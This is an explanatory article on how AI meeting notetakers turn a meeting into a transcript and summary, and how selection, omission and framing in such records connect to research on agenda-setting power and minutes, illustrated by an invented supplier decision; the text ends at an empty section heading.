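# AI-written meeting summaries and agendas: how they influence what organizations decide

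## How an AI notetaker turns a meeting into a record

An AI notetaker is software that records a meeting, converts the speech into text and writes a summary, usually with a list of tasks. It may join a video call as an extra participant, run inside the calling software, or run on a separate device that a participant brings. ABC News' *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (2026) describes how the recap of an hour-long call can arrive seconds after the call ends. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text, writes the summary from a prompt, which in most products the vendor has written in advance.

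Meetings produced several kinds of text long before this, and people use them for different purposes.

| Text | What it contains | What people use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The words spoken, in order, with speakers' names where the software can assign them | Looking up exactly what somebody said |
| Summary | A shortened account of the discussion | Catching up on a missed meeting, or remembering one |
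| Minutes | The record that a body formally approves as its own | Establishing, sometimes years later, what the body decided |
| Action item | A task that the record assigns to a person after the meeting | Following up the work |
| Agenda | The matters for a coming meeting, in order | Preparing for that meeting and steering it |

A summary may read like minutes, but it has no official standing unless the group adopts it, and nobody has to read it before it goes out. Members who approve their minutes, by contrast, have had a chance to object to them. A summary can still matter a good deal, because absent colleagues may read nothing else and whoever prepares the next agenda (some tools now draft agendas too) is likely to start from it. Political scientists use the term agenda-setting power for the influence that comes from controlling which matters and options a group considers, in what order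 and in what terms.

### How widely organizations use notetakers

Most of the available figures come from companies that sell these tools. Over 50 million people used AI meeting notes in Google Meet in June 2025, according to Google's *Alphabet earnings Q2 2025* (2025). In April 2026, Google reported more than 110 million monthly attendees, 8.5 times as many as a year earlier, according to AllMind's *Google Meet adding in-person ‘Take Notes for me’ and Drive ‘projects’* (2026). That growth implies about 13 million attendees in spring 2025, so either use roughly quadrupled by June of that year or Google counted differently. An "attendee" may be anyone who was present while a colleague's notetaker ran. Zoom (2026) reported 184% more paid users of its AI Companion than a year before, and 1.5 million licensed users of its My Notes notetaker.

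Surveys of workers are probably a better guide, though their sponsors also have interests. In a July 2026 survey of 500 employed US adults, 33.4% said an AI notetaker had been present in their work meetings (with a margin of error of 4.4 points), and another 22.4% could not say whether anyone had recorded their meetings (KEYT, *AI notetakers have sat in on 1 in 3 US workers' meetings*, 2026). Kolmogorov Law, the law firm that commissioned the survey and produced the article, has a commercial interest in the legal worries it raises. *Gen Zers are using AI to skip meetings* (Lazarus, 2025) reports a lower figure for a narrower question. In a survey by Software Finder, a platform for finding business software, 19% of full-time workers said they generate meeting notes with AI. The results are compatible, since one person's notetaker covers everyone on the call. Three in ten of Software Finder's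 respondents had skipped a meeting and relied on the AI's notes. For comparison, Gallup found that 52% of US workers used AI of any kind in their jobs in the second quarter of 2026 (Kemp, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, 2026).

### From the room to the transcript

In an invented example, four people at a catering company meet for twenty minutes around one laptop to choose a vegetable supplier. Tom, who does the purchasing, proposes a two-year contract with a firm called Tarn, which is 12% cheaper than the present supplier. Elena, who keeps the accounts, likes the price. Marek, who runs the kitchen, opposes the contract because Tarn delivered late on four of twenty mornings during a spring trial, and lunch was late each time. While he is still speaking, Elena says, "He's right about that." Priya, the chair, ends the discussion by saying, "All right, we go with Tarn. Tom, you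 draft the contract, and let's check those delivery figures before anyone signs." Marek shakes his head. He holds the minority view, which here means a view held by few of the participants, whatever social group they belong to.

Someone has to start the recording. In Google's product, the host can turn on notes for a single call or for all calls, as Google's *Take notes for me* explains. An administrator sets the default for the whole organization. Google (2026) left a new default setting off for several enterprise and education plans and let users override the administrator's choice. The same tool now works in physical rooms and in meetings on Zoom or Teams, according to UC Today's *Google Cloud Next 2026* (2026).

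An AI notetaker first loses information at the microphone, which picks up only sound. It misses Marek's shake of the head, as well as any slide or sheet of paper that everybody in the room is looking at. *AutoMeet* (2025), a study of automated meetings in automotive engineering, lists such non-verbal cues among the difficulties of summarizing meetings, along with people talking over one another and topics that drift. The three people facing Marek know that he was still unhappy at the end, but someone who reads the record the next day has no way to know.

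Speech recognition comes next. Researchers measure its quality by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The average hides large differences between speakers. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 recognition systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. Each test compared a standard accent (mainstream US English, or in one set southern British English) with the accent in that set with the highest average error. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26, for Vietnamese speakers of English reading from *The Little Prince*.

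Newer systems did not reliably close the gap, which shrank by a statistically significant amount in only two of the eight sets. In one of those two, the most recent releases widened it again. Some new releases were far worse than their predecessors for particular speakers. On one set of sentences, Meta's MMS, from 2023, had an error rate 65 points higher than an earlier version of OpenAI's Whisper for people with a Nkore accent, from Uganda. Metzger and colleagues attribute this to how developers test their systems. Only 12 of the 61 benchmark evaluations in the systems' technical reports gave any consideration to accent, so a developer could make a system worse for many speakers without seeing it in the scores. The researchers deliberately measured worst-case gaps, and most of the recordings are of people reading aloud. Using read speech probably makes the systems look better than they are,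 since even some recent models showed a gap of about 20 points in the one unscripted set.

Native speakers also get unequal results. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested four commercial recognizers on people from the Pacific Northwest of the United States. The mean word error rate was 15% for Caucasian American speakers, 20% for African American, 21% for Yakama and 23% for ChicanX speakers. The evidence is thin, since the study used 2022 systems and only 16 people, who read word lists. IBM's recognizer did equally badly for Caucasian American and African American speakers. The vendor mattered at least as much as the speaker's group. Amazon's recognizer had a lower error rate for its worst-served group, 13%, than any of the other three had for its best. The people in a meeting usually don't choose the recognizer. Results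 are uneven in Chinese too. *Summary of the ChinaVoices Challenge 2026* (2026) reports that the leading systems had more trouble with Hakka, Chaoshan and Southern Min speech than with northeastern Mandarin.

The effect of transcription errors on a decision depends on which words are wrong. *OSynth* (2026), an evaluation of meeting understanding, found that one recognition system's main errors were in names, numbers and dates, and technical terms. Giving the software samples of the speakers' voices and workplace material such as member lists, slides and agendas helped mainly with these errors. A customer can therefore reduce them if an administrator knows the option exists and agrees to share the material. Nobody at the catering company has done so, and Marek's "late four mornings out of twenty" enters the transcript as "late for mornings out of twenty". Somebody reading the transcript slowly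 might notice the error and guess the number.

### Who said it

The software must also work out who said what, a step engineers call diarization. On a video call where everyone has a separate connection, the software takes the speaker's name from their account. When people in a room share one microphone, it has to tell their voices apart by sound.

Software tells speakers apart well in orderly meetings. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) compared a program's output for seven US city meetings with speaker turns marked by research assistants. It measured diarization error, which is the share of speaking time that the program missed, invented or gave to the wrong person. The error was 6.8% or less in council-style sessions, where people mostly take turns, and between 17% and 22% in school committees and subcommittees, where the audio was noisier and more talk overlapped.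 The assistants had started from the program's own draft and corrected it, which may make the program look somewhat more accurate than it was.

Ordinary office meetings are harder still. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (Vispute, Mishra and Saxena, 2026) tested five commercial transcription services on 129 office meetings, each recorded by a single device in the room, with about 30% of the speech overlapping. Error rates ranged from 34% to 55%, counting both wrong words and words placed under the wrong speaker. Much of this is mishearing, since the best service's error rate was still about 30% when speaker labels were ignored. Deepgram's rose from about 32% without speaker labels to 55% with them, but the two measures align the text differently, so the difference is only a rough guide to how much the labels add. The study was done at Foyer, a company that makes a rival system,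 but the ranking does not simply favour Foyer's product, since ElevenLabs beat it at assigning speech to speakers within a single meeting.

Some tools also try to recognize the same person from one meeting to the next, with widely varying results. The 129 meetings had 12 speakers in total, but the set-up built on OpenAI's transcription counted 71 and PyannoteAI's counted 75. Splitting one person's remarks among several identities would make it hard to use such a tool to find out what that person has said over the year.

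Misattribution, which means crediting a statement or position to the wrong speaker, is especially likely with short remarks. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) describes how recognition software can join one person's brief utterance to someone else's longer one and put both under one name. Elena said "He's right about that" in the middle of Marek's speech, and the transcript includes it in his turn. As a result, the transcript shows only one person accepting that Tarn was unreliable, when two had.

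Hardly any reader would catch a wrong name, because it looks like any other name, whereas a garbled word is often easy to spot. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) points out that to check the name, somebody has to find the moment in the recording and listen. Many people who receive a summary will not have the recording.

### From the transcript to the email

These errors may matter less than the percentages suggest once an LLM has condensed the text. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), a review of two research competitions, argues that an LLM can often correct faulty words and labels from context, so the standard error rates may overstate the effect on users. *Afrispeech-Dialog* (2025), which tested summaries of conversations in African-accented English, offers some support for this. Summaries from machine and human transcripts did not differ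 significantly on a measure of overall similarity in meaning. However, an LLM acting as judge scored the summaries from machine transcripts an average of 2 to 5 points lower for many models.

Errors that survive can become harder to see, because the LLM turns them into good prose. *SAUCE* (2026) follows one Spanish telephone call through machine transcription and translation. With clean input, the summary stated that a man called Carlos had not received assistance. When the input contained errors from both steps, it stated that Carlos had shown a lack of interest. Other passages stayed true but became more generic, and links between facts disappeared. This is only one conversation, and most meetings aren't translated, but the same mechanism applies to Marek's mornings. Given "late for mornings out of twenty", an LLM will probably write something safe about the timing of deliveries, and the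 reader will no longer see the odd phrase that could have alerted them to the error.

Before summarizing a long transcript, the software may split it into pieces. Current LLMs can read an hour-long transcript at once, so some vendors may skip this step, but splitting by topic still gives readers useful headings. It can also make an argument that recurs during a meeting look minor. If Marek had raised the late deliveries at the start of a long meeting and again just before the decision, the summary could have listed them under two headings, each time as a passing remark. The vendor decides how the transcript is split, and readers see only the resulting headings.

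The model then receives a prompt, often with a template that fixes the sections of the summary. The vendor writes these instructions, and in some products an administrator or the host can choose among several versions. The wording strongly affects what the summary includes. The prompt used in the competition review specified a comprehensive summary of about 200 words for meetings of two to eight people, which is 25 words per person in a meeting of eight. The quoted instructions did not mention disagreements or the reasons behind a decision. That was reasonable for comparing transcription systems, but if a company used the same prompt for its supplier meeting, the model would determine whether the summary included Marek's objection. A reader could notice that a summary has no section on objections, but couldn't tell from that whether anyone had objected.

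Extracting action items is a separate step, often with its own form for recording each task, its owner and its deadline. "Tom, you draft the contract" fits the form well. "Let's check those delivery figures before anyone signs" has no owner or date, so it is easy to lose. Yet that check was the only result of Marek's objection. Without it, the record no longer shows that the figures must be checked before signing, and Tom could get the contract signed in good faith.

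Last, the tool sends the result out. Google's *Take notes with me for in person meetings is now available* (2026) describes a typical arrangement: summary, action items and complete transcript go into one document, and a link to it arrives by email. Settings that few participants ever look at may determine who else receives it. Angelo (2026), in *A senior comms exec says your AI notetaker could be your company’s*, quotes a consultant whose clients have had notes of confidential meetings go to the wrong people. In the catering company all four get the email, and so does the managing director, who was not there:

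> The team agreed to move to Tarn, cutting vegetable costs by 12%. They also discussed delivery times. Next step: Tom to draft the two-year contract.

Every sentence of it is true. Three terms help to describe what has happened to the discussion.

- Selection is the choice of which points to keep: out of twenty minutes of talk, the email keeps the price, the decision and Tom's task.
- Omission is the absence of a point that somebody made: the four late mornings are missing, and so is the check that was to come before signing.
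- Framing is the choice of wording and emphasis that makes the same facts point one way or another: "they also discussed delivery times" turns Marek's reason for opposing the contract into a topic on which everyone had a chat.

Every summary leaves things out, and a person taking notes would also have cut most of those twenty minutes. An omission is a fault only if the missing point was relevant to the decision or to what people did afterwards. It takes measurement to establish how often summaries drop objections, and whether they drop some people's more than others', because this example is a single invented case.

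### A recap system tested on real meetings

Vendors seldom publish how their notetakers work. *Summaries, Highlights, and Action Items* (Asthana, Hilleli and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed account of a prototype that a team from Microsoft and the University of Michigan built and tried on employees' own meetings. The team started from the idea that people want a record for two different purposes and designed a recap for each.

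The "highlights" recap is for planning. One language model goes through the transcript one utterance at a time, using about ten surrounding utterances as context, and picks out key points and action items. A second model rewrites these in the third person so that they make sense alone. For example, "I will finish this by Friday" becomes a statement that Serena will finish the slides by Friday. The "hierarchical" recap is for understanding how a discussion went. It divides the whole meeting into titled chapters by topic and gives a short note for every eight utterances, with the transcript underneath. An objection like Marek's would at least fall within the part of the discussion covered by one of those notes, but it would appear in the highlights only if the first model picked it out as a key point or action item.

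Asthana and colleagues trained the models on data from crowd workers outside the organization, who had marked changes of topic, key points and action items in meetings they had not attended. The team acknowledges that these workers' sense of what is important differs from that of people who have to live with the decision.

Seven Microsoft employees tried both recaps in 90-minute interviews. Each brought the transcript of a recent meeting, looked for the important points in the recaps, and corrected them while thinking aloud. They found most of the text understandable and helpful, even with its errors. Four valued the highlights as reminders, and six liked the chapters for a quick overview; one thought a colleague who had missed a meeting could understand it in five minutes.

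Participants complained that the highlights left out the discussion behind decisions. One participant's group had talked at length before settling on a smaller dataset, but the participant said the highlights had "No notes about any of that discussion." Participants also wanted to know who had made a decision, and why. Asthana and colleagues describe the highlights as efficient but lacking depth in capturing different viewpoints. Six participants found some of the highlights irrelevant to them. Four were referred to by the wrong pronoun, which made some of them uncomfortable. This mistake was more common with non-Western names. The researchers add that such a system may give one name to everyone who joins from the same conference room.

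Participants readily edited existing notes but found it harder to add missing ones. Four managed it, and three of those had to go back to the raw transcript to think of what to add. This suggests that people correct the notes in a recap more easily than they fill in what is missing, even when they were at the meeting. One participant was also wary of deleting notes because others might need them.

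Perhaps the most consequential finding is that participants saw the highlights as the version to share for agreement and accountability. None would have used the hierarchical recap for that, probably because it was too long. So the version most likely to become a group's working record also contained the least about reasons and differing views. The study can't show how general this is, because it had only seven participants, all technically minded and at one company. Their meetings were mostly research updates and project discussions, with no contested choice like the one about Tarn. The prototype also ran on small models, because the team did not want to process sensitive meetings with a large LLM. A current model would write better sentences and might infer more from context, but a short list would still have to leave out most of the meeting.

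Other designs let people intervene earlier. In *MeetMap* (Chen, Yap and colleagues, 2025), ten pairs of people built a visual map of their discussion as they talked. In one version, the AI summarized what each person said, and the pair arranged the summaries into questions, ideas, and points for and against. In another, the AI drafted the map and the pair edited it. Participants preferred both versions to shared notes with periodic AI summaries. They also found it less awkward to change the AI's text than a colleague's. When they built the map themselves, they felt more in control and were less willing to tolerate the AI's errors, but the AI-drafted map was more convenient for reviewing the discussion after the meeting.

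## How control of agendas and minutes changes decisions

The managing director of the catering company learned of the Tarn deal from an email that left out Marek's reason for opposing it. Political scientists and economists studied agenda-setting power for decades before software wrote such emails. Most of their evidence comes from city politics, mathematical models and laboratory committees. None of the work on agendas described below involved meeting summaries, so each result needs a separate argument to show that it applies to them.

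### Keeping a matter from being decided at all

"Two Faces of Power" (1962), by the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, criticized the treatment of power in Robert Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961) (Stone, 2006). Dahl had judged who was influential in New Haven by looking at who got their way in actual decisions. A researcher who does that will miss every matter that somebody kept from reaching a decision. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), Bachrach and Baratz called this kind of exclusion "nondecision-making" and defined it as limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. If Priya never allowed an item on late deliveries, a researcher who counted votes at her company would find no disagreement about them.

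Bachrach and Baratz define power narrowly. A has power over B only if the two want different things and B gives way for fear of losing something that matters more. They illustrate this with an armed sentry who orders a man to halt. If the man is a trained soldier who obeys sentries as a matter of course, the sentry has exercised no power over him, because the two never disagreed. By this test an AI notetaker has no power over anyone, since it threatens nobody. What happened to Marek's objection is closer to what they call manipulation, which they class with force because the person on the receiving end has no choice about what to do. The managing director can't decide whether to insist on checking the delivery figures if he has never heard of the check. The fit is imperfect because manipulation implies a manipulator, and a language model can drop an objection without anybody at the company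 or the vendor wanting it dropped.

Critics objected that nobody can observe a decision that was never taken. Countless matters are missing from any agenda, most of them because no one cares about them. A researcher who blames the powerful for one of these absences may only be revealing what he or she thinks the group ought to discuss. Bachrach and Baratz answered one of these critics, Geoffrey Debnam, in *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975). In their book *Power and Poverty* (1970), they had already made the idea easier to test by advising researchers to look for a grievance, open or hidden, that somebody had kept from getting a hearing. If researchers found no grievance, they were to presume that people agreed.

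Recording a meeting removes part of this difficulty. The transcript shows that Marek raised the late deliveries, so anyone who has it can check whether the summary and the next agenda include them. It doesn't show what Marek considered raising but didn't.

### Three options and the order of the votes

The person who controls the order of votes can affect the decision even when every option is considered. Suppose Marek, Tom and Elena have to spend leftover money on a new oven (A), a second van (B) or a staff bonus (C). Priya has no vote, but she sets the order of the votes.

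- Marek prefers the oven to the van and the van to the bonus (A over B over C).
- Tom prefers the van to the bonus and the bonus to the oven (B over C over A).
- Elena prefers the bonus to the oven and the oven to the van (C over A over B).

Marek and Elena would choose the oven over the van, Marek and Tom would choose the van over the bonus, and Tom and Elena would choose the bonus over the oven. Each option therefore loses to one of the others by two votes to one. If Priya puts two options to a vote and then sets the winner against the third, the result depends on which two she picks first.

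| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oven against van | Oven | Oven against bonus | Bonus |
| Van against bonus | Van | Van against oven | Oven |
| Bonus against oven | Bonus | Bonus against van | Van |

The option that Priya introduces last wins every time, so she can have whichever she likes without a vote of her own.

This assumes sincere voting, in which members choose the option they like better at each vote without looking ahead. Palfrey (2014), in *Experiments in Political Economy*, works through what happens when they do look ahead. In the first row, Marek can see that the oven would lose to the bonus, his last choice, whereas the van would beat it, so he votes for the van in the first vote and the van wins. Looking ahead also changes the result to the bonus in the second row and to the oven in the third. Each order still produces a different result,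 but to predict it, Priya has to know whether her colleagues look ahead.

People seem to learn this foresight slowly. In Eckel and Holt's (1989) *Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments*, groups voted repeatedly on simple agendas, sincerely at first and more strategically with experience. Meeting several times with the same preferences encouraged strategic voting more than telling everyone how many members held each set of preferences. Palfrey also describes an experiment by Roberta Herzberg and Rick Wilson in which one person voted alongside four simulated members and had enough information to work out exactly how they would vote. Sincere voting still decided the result more often than strategic voting.

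The example depends on a cycle. If one option would beat each of the others in a straight vote (a Condorcet winner), members who vote sincerely will choose it whatever the order, provided that every vote is between two single options. Groups with a clear favourite are therefore fairly safe from this trick, but order can still affect their decisions in other ways. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy had laboratory committees accept or reject each proposal in a known series. Members traded votes in a way that favoured the early proposals. Chairs who controlled the sequence arranged it to their own advantage, and the other members punished them only weakly, because chairs returned favours more often than ordinary members did.

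### How far an agenda can move a group

The political scientist Richard McKelvey studied how far an agenda setter could move a group when the options vary continuously. His theorem, first published in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), covers decisions with at least two dimensions, such as how much to spend on each of two things. Such decisions are very unlikely to have a plan that no other plan can beat. Without one, a series of majority votes can lead from any plan to any other.

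Suppose, for example, that Tom, Elena and Marek must set next year's spending, in thousands, on kitchen equipment and vans. Tom's ideal is 20 for equipment and 20 for vans, Elena's is 40 and 20, and Marek's is 30 and 40. On a graph with equipment spending on one axis and van spending on the other, each member prefers whichever plan is closer to his or her ideal in a straight line. The company now spends 30 on equipment and 26 on vans. Somebody proposes three changes, one after the other.

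| Plan (equipment, vans) | Distance from Tom's ideal | From Elena's | From Marek's | Who votes for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 26 (present) | 11.7 | 11.7 | 14.0 | |
| 30, 15 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 25.0 | Tom and Elena |
| 12, 25 | 9.4 | 28.4 | 23.4 | Tom and Marek |
| 50, 45 | 39.1 | 26.9 | 20.6 | Elena and Marek |

Each change wins by two votes to one, but all three members end up worse off than they started. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), McKelvey extended the result to preferences that aren't based on straight-line distance. He required only that members' preferences be continuous and that no two members' preferences coincide in any neighbourhood of the space. He noted that agendas could reach virtually any point, including points that everybody likes less than some alternative.

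*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) lists the many conditions a setter needs for this to work. The setter must know everyone's preferences and be free to propose as many changes as the route needs, however extreme. Members must vote for a proposal even if they like it only slightly more than the current one. They must also vote sincerely, either because the setter reveals the proposals one at a time or because they don't look ahead. If Tom had known where the three changes to the budget were leading, he would have voted against the first. Finally, the status quo must not be voted on last, because the setter could then win only with a plan that beats it directly. Parliamentary procedure in English-speaking countries normally does put it last.

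Feld and colleagues also show that it is much easier to move a group towards the centre of its members' views than away from it. They measure the setter's room to manoeuvre by the size of the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every line dividing the members' ideals so that no more than half lie on either side. The smaller the yolk, the more proposals a setter needs to reach an extreme plan, and the agenda soon becomes too long to be practical. A setter can therefore manipulate three people at the corners of a triangle, as at the catering company, more easily than a large group spread evenly around a common centre.

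Laboratory committees tend to reach similar outcomes even with an open agenda. Palfrey describes 65 five-member committees run by Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott (1978), in which any member could propose a change at any time and a majority decided when to stop. The experimenters paid each member according to the final outcome. Outcomes clustered near the Condorcet winner when there was one, and they clustered in much the same way after a small change in one member's preferences removed it. So a voting cycle does not by itself produce chaos, and the agenda setter's control of the proposals is important.

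Foresight does not always protect a group from whoever sets its agenda. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987) points out that the theory showing foresight to be a strong defence assumed one type of agenda, in which amendments are voted on in pairs. Legislatures and committees often use other types, and a setter who can choose among all the common ones has more influence, even over strategic voters. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) presents a stronger result. In its model, the setter proposes one policy at a time and adapts each proposal to whatever the last vote left in place. The voters are sophisticated and the setter can't make binding promises about later proposals, yet she obtains her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever policy the group starts with. The result depends on a condition on preferences that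 holds when there are many possible policies. The theorem assumes ideal voters, so it is perhaps less useful for predicting what happens in an office than for showing how much the details of procedure matter.

### A single proposal, take it or leave it

An agenda setter can also gain without a voting cycle, by offering the group only one proposal. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) modelled a school superintendent who wants the largest possible budget and needs half the voters to approve it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level fixed in advance by law.

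In a hypothetical case, a superintendent who wants the largest budget she can get proposes one to a committee. If the committee refuses, the budget is 30. The committee's median member wants 50 (half of the others want no more than that, and half want no less). If members dislike a budget that is too large as much as one that is too small by the same amount, the median member will accept anything up to 70, because 70 and 30 are both 20 away from her ideal. Everyone who wants more than 50 also prefers 70 to 30, and with the median member they form a majority. The superintendent therefore proposes 70, or 69 to be safe. She could not get 75, because the median member would rather have 30. A proposer whose own ideal was 60 would ask for 60.

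In general, if the median member's ideal budget is *m* and the fallback is a smaller budget *q*, the largest budget that can pass is 2*m* − *q*. A smaller fallback therefore lets the setter pass a larger budget.

| Fallback if the committee refuses | Highest budget that passes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 90 |
| 30 | 70 |
| 45 | 55 |
| 50 or more | Nothing above the fallback |

Romer and Rosenthal conclude that voters may be better off if the superintendent can spend some money without asking them. If she needs approval for everything, rejecting her budget means having no school at all, so the median member has to accept a budget of 100. If the law lets her spend 30 without approval, the median member can hold her to 70. The fallback can also be quite arbitrary. Oregon calculated the amount a school district could levy without a vote from the district's spending in 1916, increased by 6%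 a year.

The model assumes a single vote in which everyone takes part, a setter who knows what the voters want, and no rival proposals. If members can put rival proposals to a vote, the setter loses most of the advantage. Even without rival proposals, setters in laboratory experiments exploit their position less than the model predicts. Palfrey reviews an experiment by Cheryl Eavey and Gary Miller (1984) in which the setters knew everybody's payoffs and the other members knew only their own. Outcomes moved in the setters' favour, but the setters left the others noticeably more than they had to, whether they could make one offer or several. The participants could haggle and had no practice, so it is hard to tell whether the setters were being fair or cautious.

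Romer and Rosenthal assume that everybody knows the fallback, but in an organization, people may learn it from a summary or a briefing paper. If the wording leads the median member to believe that the fallback is 20 when it is really 30, she will accept 80. Whoever describes the fallback can therefore help a proposal pass without writing any of the proposal. This extension of the model follows directly if readers believe what they read, but no experiment described here tested it with a summary.

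### The flying club and its laboratory test

Michael Levine, a lawyer and economist, and Charles Plott, an economist, had a chance to try out an agenda on a real group. They belonged to a large flying club that had to decide how many aircraft to buy and which types. Plott and Levine (1978) recall in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* that earlier meetings had narrowed hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and that members held strong and conflicting opinions about those that remained. The club was to decide by majority vote at a single meeting.

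The club asked the pair to devise an orderly way of voting. According to Palfrey, they had a rough idea, from discussions and personal acquaintance, of what other members wanted, and they designed an agenda to produce the fleet they themselves liked best. The club chose that fleet. A questionnaire afterwards gave the pair fuller information on members' preferences, and another fleet turned out to be a Condorcet winner, meaning it would have beaten each alternative in a head-to-head majority vote. This is a single case, and nobody can rerun the meeting with a different agenda to see what the club would have chosen.

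They therefore tested the idea in the laboratory. Each committee had 21 members and five options, A to E, and the experimenters paid members according to which option won. The payments made A the Condorcet winner, meaning it would beat every other option in a head-to-head vote. E would lose to every other option, while B, C and D formed a cycle. A could still lose because members voted between groups of options. One agenda began with a vote between A and B on one side and C, D and E on the other. A member who liked A best and B least might well vote against the first group to avoid ending up with B. If enough members did so, A was eliminated in the first vote without ever facing another option alone.

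Plott and Levine assumed that people choose between bundles of options by comparing the best option in each, the worst, or the average. They estimated from pilot sessions how often people used each rule, then designed agendas to produce particular winners. Their predictions were right for every agenda but one. The committee that used that agenda chose A, and it was the only committee that the experimenters had allowed to take a straw vote on the later stages. Members of the other committees could talk, but not state their exact payoffs, make threats or offer side payments.

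Palfrey argues that these results are weak evidence about whether people can vote strategically, because members began with no information about one another's preferences and the discussion apparently gave them too little. The criticism is fair, but this lack of information also makes the experiment more relevant to offices, where people often don't know how their colleagues rank the options. The straw vote may have protected the committee by showing members what everybody preferred, though this is evidence from only one committee. Eckel and Holt found that information about others' preferences helped less than experience did. Plott and Levine claimed only that an agenda can control a decision "within a range of circumstances", and said that the boundaries of the range were unknown.

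Members may not notice that someone is steering their decisions. In Plott and Merlob's *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, a designer steered group choices through subcommittees, chairs and voting rules, but participants still thought the procedure was fair. So a group's satisfaction with how it reached a decision is weak evidence that nobody steered it.

### Attention, and what a summary can control

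Communication researchers use "agenda-setting" differently, to mean the influence of the news on which issues people think are important. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw introduced the term in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 US presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the main issues, and compared the answers with how much the news media serving the town covered each issue. The two rankings were almost the same, with correlations above 0.9.

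That study can't show whether the media led voters or followed them. It also compared voters as a group with the media as a group, so it reveals little about any one voter. Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder dealt with the first problem in *News That Matters* (1987) by showing people television news that they had edited to include more stories on a chosen issue. The viewers came to consider that issue more important. Neither work involved a group that had to make a decision.

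Of these ideas, attention applies best to meeting summaries. Like a front page, a summary can give the saving more prominence than the late deliveries, which will lead a managing director who reads it to think about price. A summary can't vote or propose motions, so it can't do what Priya did with the oven and the van, or what the superintendent did with the school budget.

The effect becomes agenda control in the stricter sense when somebody uses the summary to prepare the next meeting. If Priya copies the action items into her agenda, the delivery figures will not be on it. If she lets a tool write the agenda from the summary, the figures may be missing without anyone choosing to leave them out. The group then fails to decide something that one of its members asked it to decide. Bachrach and Baratz described the same outcome, but as an intended one. If a tool also worded the options or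 ordered them for a vote, the models of McKelvey and of Romer and Rosenthal would apply too.

Marek can prevent this by bringing up the deliveries again, whereas newspaper readers mostly know only what they read about distant events. This difference suggests that a summary should influence people who missed the meeting more than those who attended, and should have more influence after a month than on the next day. But to correct the omission, Marek has to read the email, notice what is missing and be willing to raise a matter that looks settled. Experiments on groups whose members each hold different facts also give reason to doubt that a fact known to one person will come up in discussion.

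### How people write and use minutes

Whoever decided what went into the record had influence before AI notetakers existed. Rowe (2026), in *AI meeting scribes haven't created new power dynamics*, recalls realizing that if you take the notes and share them, "you control the narrative for that meeting". The notes become the reference for what the group discussed, what it decided, and who has to do what. Rowe regards this as a normal part of how organizations remember rather than manipulation, and argues that AI has automated it and made it harder to see. This is one person's experience, but research on minutes supports parts of it.

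Steve Whittaker, Rachel Laban and Simon Tucker studied meeting records at two service companies for *Analysing Meeting Records* (2005). People there used minutes to follow a group's progress, remind one another of commitments and settle disputes about who had promised what. The minutes therefore worked rather like a contract, and a task missing from them was easier to escape. People also complained that the minutes were sometimes inaccurate, gave too little detail about decisions and took a lot of work. Some meetings had no minutes. Many participants also kept their own notes, so the group had several partial records instead of one.

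Researchers can most easily study what minutes leave out when a full transcript also exists. The committee that sets US interest rates publishes minutes within weeks and transcripts after about five years. The minutes report most opinions without names, in phrases such as "a few participants". Mikael Apel, Marianna Blix Grimaldi and Isaiah Hull compared the two in *How Much Information Do Monetary Policy Committees Disclose?* (2019). They measured how far the committee and its chair leaned towards higher rates and how much the members agreed with one another, because they expected minutes to lose this information. They concluded that the transcripts were more informative. Professional staff write these minutes with great care, so sloppy work is not a reasonable explanation for the loss. But they write for financial markets, which react to single words, so they have a reason to be guarded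 that a team recording its choice of supplier does not.

The influence that Rowe describes often goes to whoever is left with a task nobody wanted. Linda Babcock, Maria Recalde and colleagues, in *Gender Differences in Accepting and Receiving Requests for Tasks with Low Promotability* (2017), studied jobs that everyone would like somebody else to do. In their laboratory groups of three, all members gained if one of them clicked a button, but the one who clicked gained least. In mixed groups, women volunteered more than men, received more requests to volunteer, and agreed more often when asked. The difference in volunteering disappeared in single-sex groups, so it probably has more to do with what people expect of one another than with a taste for such work. The experiment didn't test minute-taking and can't show how often women get that task, but it suggests that groups don't hand out such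 jobs at random.

It is also hard to take minutes and argue at the same time. At the companies that Whittaker and colleagues studied, taking minutes reduced what the minute-taker could contribute to the discussion. If Marek had taken the minutes at the supplier meeting, he would certainly have recorded the four late mornings, but he might have made his case less well. An AI notetaker leaves all four people free to talk, an advantage over a human minute-taker that would not show up in a comparison of the finished texts.

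A fair test of an AI summary compares it with what the group would otherwise have had, which might be careful minutes, a colleague's hurried notes or nothing at all. A minute-taker in the room can see someone shake his head, knows which disagreements have a history, and can answer questions about the notes the next day. She may also have a stake in the decision, but colleagues who know her can allow for that. What an AI notetaker includes depends partly on a prompt and a model that many other organizations also use. If a widely used product tends to leave out objections, it would affect every organization that relies on it, while a minute-taker with the same habit affects only the meetings she attends.

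## Which speakers and views summaries leave out

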